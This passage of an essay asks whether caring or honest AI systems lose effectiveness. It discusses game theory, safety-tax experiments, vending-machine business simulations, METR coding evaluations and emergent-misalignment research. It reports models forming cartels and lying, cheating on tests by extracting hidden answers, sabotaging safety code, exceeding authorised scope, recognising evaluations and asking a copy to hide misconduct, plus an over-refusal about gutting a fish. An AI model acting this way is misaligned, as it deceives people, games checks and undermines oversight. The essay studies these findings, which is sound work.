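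Even an AI that respects property might leave people with too little to live on. In the hamburger example, the AI and the human both gain if the AI buys a video for more than one hamburger and fewer than four. If the human can make one video a day and needs three hamburgers a day, he will starve at a price of two, although both sides still gain from the trade. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the gains are divided. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that we still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the motor car.

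*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues, more hopefully, that people can specialise in what AIs do relatively badly, and that humans who own AIs will spend some of their new wealth on things other humans make. It presents this as plausible and supported by history, but accepts that comparative advantage alone can't prove it. The argument also assumes that humans own the AIs, which an indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to accept for long.

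### Bargains with equals and care for the weak

Reciprocity does little to protect those who can't or won't retaliate, as programs that play the prisoner's dilemma show. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed one called a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only when it must to get cooperation in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that it does as well as a version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser against most familiar opponents. It does better against an agent that always cooperates, because it defects and scores 5, while the constrained maximiser cooperates and scores 3. An AI like this could keep every bargain with its equals and exploit anyone too weak or too trusting to punish it.

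Caring works differently because it changes how much the AI values each outcome. Suppose an AI values each outcome at its own payoff plus w times its human partner's payoff. If she delivers, delivering is worth 3 + 3w to the AI and cheating is worth 5, so it will deliver when w is above two thirds. If she cheats, delivering is worth 5w and cheating is worth 1 + w, so it will deliver when w is above a quarter. An AI with w above two thirds will therefore deliver whether she delivers or cheats, so she doesn't need to be able to retaliate or to judge character well.

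She could take advantage of this by keeping her machine, and the AI would get only the satisfaction of seeing her gain 5. It would lose influence while achieving part of what it wanted. A rival AI couldn't exploit it this way, because caring about people doesn't mean caring about a rival's paperclips. The caring AI could be generous to humans and play Tit for Tat with everyone else. It would be vulnerable mainly to rivals who acted through people, for example by paying them to ask it for favours.

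Whether an AI cares enough about people to keep them safe depends on the quality of its care as well as the strength. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very slight concern for us would be enough, even though leaving Earth its sunlight would take so little. An AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to giving people what they want might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. Or its other preferences might lead it to edit us before granting our wishes, as we might edit parasites out of nature if we could. These examples show that weak care can go wrong, but not how often it would.

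### When others reward care

Even in a bargain, care has an advantage over honesty alone, because bargains leave things out. An honest but indifferent AI might promise to leave people their farmland and then build factories that pollute the air, because nobody thought to mention air. A caring AI would notice the omission and ask about it, or avoid polluting the air. People who could verify that an AI cared about them could make simpler agreements with it and spend less on lawyers and inspectors. Another AI that wanted the land for paperclips would not get this benefit from dealing with the caring AI.

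Verified care could therefore matter a lot while humans still decide which AIs get chips, electricity and money. Developers can hold back a model they don't trust, and a head start in a growing industry can outweigh a small handicap later. But while humans have that power, an indifferent AI also has strong reason to behave well, so the caring one gains an advantage only to the extent that people can tell them apart. Once an AI can build its own power stations, it no longer needs human approval, and being trusted stops giving it an advantage.

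Transparency might also help a caring AI deal with threats, because rivals that could read its code would see whether it had really committed to refusing. But the commitment has to hold even when giving in would save people the AI loves, which is exactly when it would most want to break it. Frank's theory suggests that compassion may not be enough. People with some pride or temper are hard to blackmail because everyone can see they would rather suffer a loss than give in. A caring AI might need a similar trait, and it would have to make sure that rivals had seen it. If a rival didn't look, or didn't believe what it saw, the AI's refusal could get the people it was protecting killed.

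## What do today's AI systems show?

No AI today is a superintelligence, and nobody can yet confirm that any AI has human welfare among its final goals. Researchers can still train an AI to behave well and measure what abilities it loses, which captures part of the alignment tax. They can also compare how several AIs perform in a situation where cheating gives an advantage. This comes closer to measuring how much effectiveness an AI loses by caring about people, though it has other problems.

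### What safety training does to reasoning

Developers first train a language model on a lot of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of whether this further training makes a model weaker. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their instruction-following models had become worse at some reading and translation tests. They greatly reduced this decline by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

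Researchers asked the question again about reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed thought in one version of the training and a long chain of reasoning in the other. The researchers then tested the model on maths and science problems and asked it 1,000 harmful questions.

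| Version of the model | Correct answers in maths and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 41 per cent | 17 per cent |
| After it learned to reason | 63 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56 per cent | 31 per cent |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also left the model worse at maths and science than before it learned to reason. On 30 competition problems, its correct answers fell from 12 to 4. The training took ten minutes on eight chips.

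*SAVeR²* (2026) gives the loss a formula. If J₀ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J is its score afterwards, then

safety tax = max(0, J₀ − J).

The tax in this experiment was about 31 points for the short refusals and 7 for the reasoned ones.

These losses are very weak evidence about whether good values are a handicap. Solving a maths problem doesn't require lying or hurting people, so an AI that cares about people has as much reason as any other to get it right. The losses more likely occurred because training on 1,000 examples of thinking briefly and then refusing made the model think briefly about everything.

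After training on the reasoned refusals, another model that Huang and colleagues tested was worse at science but no safer. Its score on a science test fell from 49 to 41 per cent, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Similarly, when they asked the first model for a Spanish swear word, it worked out the right one before safety training, but afterwards it still tried to answer and got it wrong.

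Conversely, training the first model to reason raised its share of harmful answers from 17 to 60 per cent, although nobody had set out to teach it harm. Changing one of a model's habits tends to disturb others, so we wouldn't conclude that being good at maths makes an AI malicious. Developers don't yet have precise enough tools to prevent these side effects.

Researchers are finding better ways to limit how much safety training weakens a model's reasoning. Some freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning before safety training begins. *SAVeR²* describes a method that picks moderately difficult examples and rewards answers that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods had reduced the loss of reasoning ability but not eliminated it. The slight loss that remained could still give a small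 head start to a developer who skipped safety training.

### Can an honest shopkeeper win?

To measure how much scruples reduce an AI's effectiveness, we need tasks in which breaking a rule would help. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues built such a test, MACHIAVELLI, from 134 text adventure games. Agents trained to score points tended to treat other characters worse, and there was some tension between scoring well and behaving well, though the researchers found that an agent could be reasonably good at both. But each game's writers decide how many points a betrayal earns, so the scores partly reflect what they thought made a good story.

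Andon Labs, which tests AIs by having them run businesses, uses a setup closer to a market. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. In the "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location. Their instructions stress profit above everything else, though nobody tells them to cheat.

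Early results suggested that honesty was a disadvantage. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had earned about 8,000 dollars running a vending machine, well ahead of its rivals. In the competitive arena, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to 3 dollars, and it sent competitors to expensive suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, mainly because it trusted people too much. It paid one supplier that had gone out of business.

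In May, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices sometimes, but showed none of the lying or bullying seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, apparently because it behaved better.

The reasons for the poor result don't fit that reading very well. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Honesty doesn't explain any of this. Opus 4.8 also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Honesty may have contributed to that, since some Claude models bring prices down by inventing quotes from other suppliers, but Andon Labs doesn't separate the effect of honesty from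 other causes.

When Andon Labs reran Opus 4.8 with a lower limit on reasoning, it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. The company suspects that the extra reasoning had filled up the model's working memory, forcing it to summarise its notes more often and forget things. The model's values presumably didn't change between the two settings, so they can't explain the part of the shortfall that went away with less reasoning. Anthropic had also found Opus 4.8 somewhat easier than its predecessor to trick with instructions hidden in the material it reads. The same training may make a model both honest and trusting, but a superintelligence could surely be honest without being gullible.

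By September the results had changed again. The table shows the solo profits and the conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every arena game |
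| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Astra, the honest model, made the most profit, which shows that a model can lead this benchmark without lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so a few lies may have gone uncounted.

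Lying sometimes worked, though. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1. The new supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5.5 still finished last of the five. Differences in business skill appear to matter far more here than differences in honesty, so the effect of honesty is hard to see.

The table doesn't show whether turning down cartels, which Opus 5.5 did about thirty times, reduced its earnings. It earned almost 2,000 dollars less than Opus 5, but those figures come from the solo game, where there is nobody to form a cartel with. The difference is also smaller than the margin of error of about 2,100 dollars that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone.

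### Cheating the cheats

The arena gives a better idea of what dishonesty does among rivals. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two competitors not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Each bottle cost them $1.50. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

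Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them, and customers always choose the cheapest. If all three keep to the agreement, each makes 6.50 dollars a day. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 30 bottles and makes 19.20 dollars that day. Once the others match its price, each makes 6.40 dollars a day. Sol has gained 12.70 dollars on the first day, but it loses 10 cents every day after that, as well as its reputation. Undercutting the others is worthwhile if the game ends within about four months, or if they forget.

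The customers here were better off when the cartel failed. An AI that cared about them would have refused to join, while one that cared only about keeping its word would have joined and charged them 2.15 for the rest of the year. Andon Labs' tests mix these two kinds of good conduct.

They also attach unusually few consequences to misconduct. The simulated management accepted complaints but never acted on them, whereas in a real city, a shop that refused every refund might lose its licence, and a cartel could end in court. Some models also recognized that they were in a simulation, so they may have done things they wouldn't do to real people. In May, Andon Labs noted that when Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, its reason seemed to be the risk of punishment, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written about integrity. An AI that behaves well only because it might get caught could easily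 be indifferent to human values.

A cleaner experiment would compare the same model with and without a firm rule against lying, over many more runs. Suppose a model's profit typically varies by 2,000 dollars from one run to the next. With six runs of each version, the difference between the two averages would typically be off by about 1,150 dollars, so the experiment couldn't reliably detect a rule that lowered profit by 500 dollars. With 200 runs of each, the error would shrink to 200 dollars. Those 400 runs would cost about 42,000 dollars with GPT-6 Sol, at 104 dollars in fees per run.

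### Eleven hours or 270?

Models can also cheat on programming tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AIs, records how long people take to finish each of its software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's "50 per cent time horizon".

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

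| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The estimate is so uncertain that the top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

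When METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, it doesn't find out whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so we can't divide 270 by 11.3 and conclude that cheating made Sol 24 times as capable. Suppose a model tries 20 tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if we leave out the 6 cheating attempts. If the model could have solved half of those 6 honestly, a rule against cheating would reduce its success rate from 70 to 55 per cent. To find out how many it could have solved honestly, we would have to run the tasks again with cheating made impossible.

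Stealing the answers, like faking a count of paperclips, helps only an AI that wants the high score itself. If a superintelligence built its spacecraft the way Sol passed some of these tests, the spacecraft wouldn't fly. Most large projects are similar, because nobody can look up the answer and the result has to work.

### One bad lesson

Other experiments test how durable good conduct is, and whether good conduct in one area supports it in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published a result they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They didn't train it to say anything about politics or people, yet it began to praise Nazis and suggest that humans should be enslaved. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about a fifth of the time.

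When the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the model didn't become generally malicious, so the code alone wasn't the cause. The model that did become malicious seems to have learned what sort of character would give a stranger unsafe code without saying so, and then behaved like that character elsewhere.

Anthropic found the same pattern later that year, using training much closer to what its own models go through. It gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in general. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12 per cent of cases. The researchers could largely prevent this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating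 was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but learning to cheat no longer seemed to give it a bad character overall.

These results suggest that an AI's values may not fail independently. In these models, honesty, kindness and restraint seem to be connected, so one bad lesson damages them all. One good lesson might likewise improve an AI in many ways. This connection would make small accidents less likely to damage an AI's human values, but it would also make those values more vulnerable to a mistake about what kind of agent to be.

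In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the finding minor good news. They think weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected, but give two reasons why the finding is only weak evidence about superintelligence. The first is that the model's learned idea of "good" is probably only similar to real goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to what is socially acceptable. One older model refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. A superintelligence that took a slightly wrong idea of goodness to its extreme might produce something horrible.

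Yudkowsky and Soares's second reason is that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Light training can make today's models claim to have good or bad values, and a model may talk well about ethics in one conversation and act badly in the next. They think what matters is the mechanism that determines which character the model plays.

The experiments give their second point some support. If a few thousand examples can make a polite assistant praise Hitler, its politeness was never very deep. But the experiments also show how different today's models are from the agents in the story of Gandhi's pill, because GPT-4o had no way to refuse the training. A superintelligence that cared about people would see what such examples were likely to do to it and would try not to learn from them, so its care could be much harder to train away.

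### Mistakes without a purpose

All this assumes that a misbehaving AI is pursuing something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AIs that fail are following a wrong goal or just being inconsistent. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose four heaters should each keep a room at 20 degrees. If they all settle at 23, the bias is 3, the variance is 0 and the error is 9. If two settle at 17 and two at 23, the average is 20, so the bias is 0, but the variance and the error are both 9. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

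The researchers gave several models a set of tasks, including science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and repeated each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Long answers were also more incoherent than short answers to the same question, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

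Within one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AIs may cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the paperclip maximiser is a poor model of the rival that an AI that cared about human values would face.

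However, error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a model reduced its squared bias from 8 to 0.5 and its variance from 2 to 1.5, it would be steadier and more accurate, but its error-incoherence would rise from 20 to 75 per cent. Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging nine independent heaters from the second set would cut the variance from 9 to 1, while averaging nine from the first would still give 23 degrees. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers did make models more coherent. An AI can likewise compare and combine plans before acting, but it cannot do this with an attack it has already launched.

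The experiment doesn't favour either side, since the researchers didn't test whether models with better values were more consistent. A caring AI would endanger the people it cared about if it lost track of its plans halfway through. The models were also fairly old by the time the paper appeared, and several models in Andon Labs' tests can now run a business for a simulated year without becoming incoherent. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating doesn't look like random error, because the model kept finding ways to get a higher score.

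### Which models do developers choose?

While people still decide which AIs to release, an AI's conduct directly affects its influence. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The model won't have customers for now, which is a far greater loss than earning a few per cent less in a vending machine business.

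OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation based on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra was also more capable than Sol and made more money in Andon Labs' tests, so a developer can evidently improve a model's conduct and abilities together.

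OpenAI ran that test on its own product, and it covers only one kind of misconduct. A model that misbehaved in 3 per cent of cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its cheating, so developers don't reject every model that misbehaves.

Developers can only reject models for misbehaviour they notice. A model that misbehaves whenever it gets the chance, in one test out of ten, has about a half per cent chance of getting through 50 tests undetected. If it could recognise 95 per cent of those tests and behave well in them, its chance would rise to 78 per cent. Among models that misbehave, selection would therefore strongly favour those that are good at recognising tests. METR found that Sol often reasoned about being evaluated, and OpenAI told METR about a case in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself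 to hide evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious the misbehaviour was, and said that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it.

OpenAI is also selecting here for something closer to corrigibility than to care. An AI that left its authorised scope to warn a hospital about a security flaw would fail the same test as one that did so to steal money. If developers keep selecting this way, the first superintelligence may follow instructions carefully, or appear to, and how it feels about people will depend on other parts of its training.

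### From vending machines to superintelligence

GPT-6 Astra earned 15,515 dollars honestly, but it might have earned more if it had also been willing to lie. A rule against lying can only remove options, so a version of Astra that chose its lies perfectly would have earned at least as much. Today's models invent quotes that gain them nothing and break agreements that were making them money, so their results may understate how profitable dishonesty would be for a superintelligence that lied only when it was sure to gain.

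Greater ability would help an honest AI too, because it could find more plans that needed no lies. These experiments could eventually help to show whether the gap between honest and dishonest AIs would grow or shrink. Researchers could give each new model a firm rule against lying, compare it with the same model without the rule, and see whether the rule reduced profits by, say, 10 per cent in one generation and 5 per cent in the next. A steady fall in the lost profits would be some evidence that very capable agents can have scruples and still be effective, while a rise would be a warning that they may not.

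Even a clear trend would come from low-stakes tests. A model that won't lie to save 35 cents on a soda might lie to gain control of a country, and no one can safely test this. Conduct could also change from one version to the next. A few weeks after Opus 4.8 had behaved fairly well, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a new Claude model that formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Opus 5 also formed cartels, but Opus 5.5 did not. Because conduct varied this much among models that Anthropic released within a few months, a prediction about superintelligence extrapolated from two of today's models would depend mostly on which two we chose.
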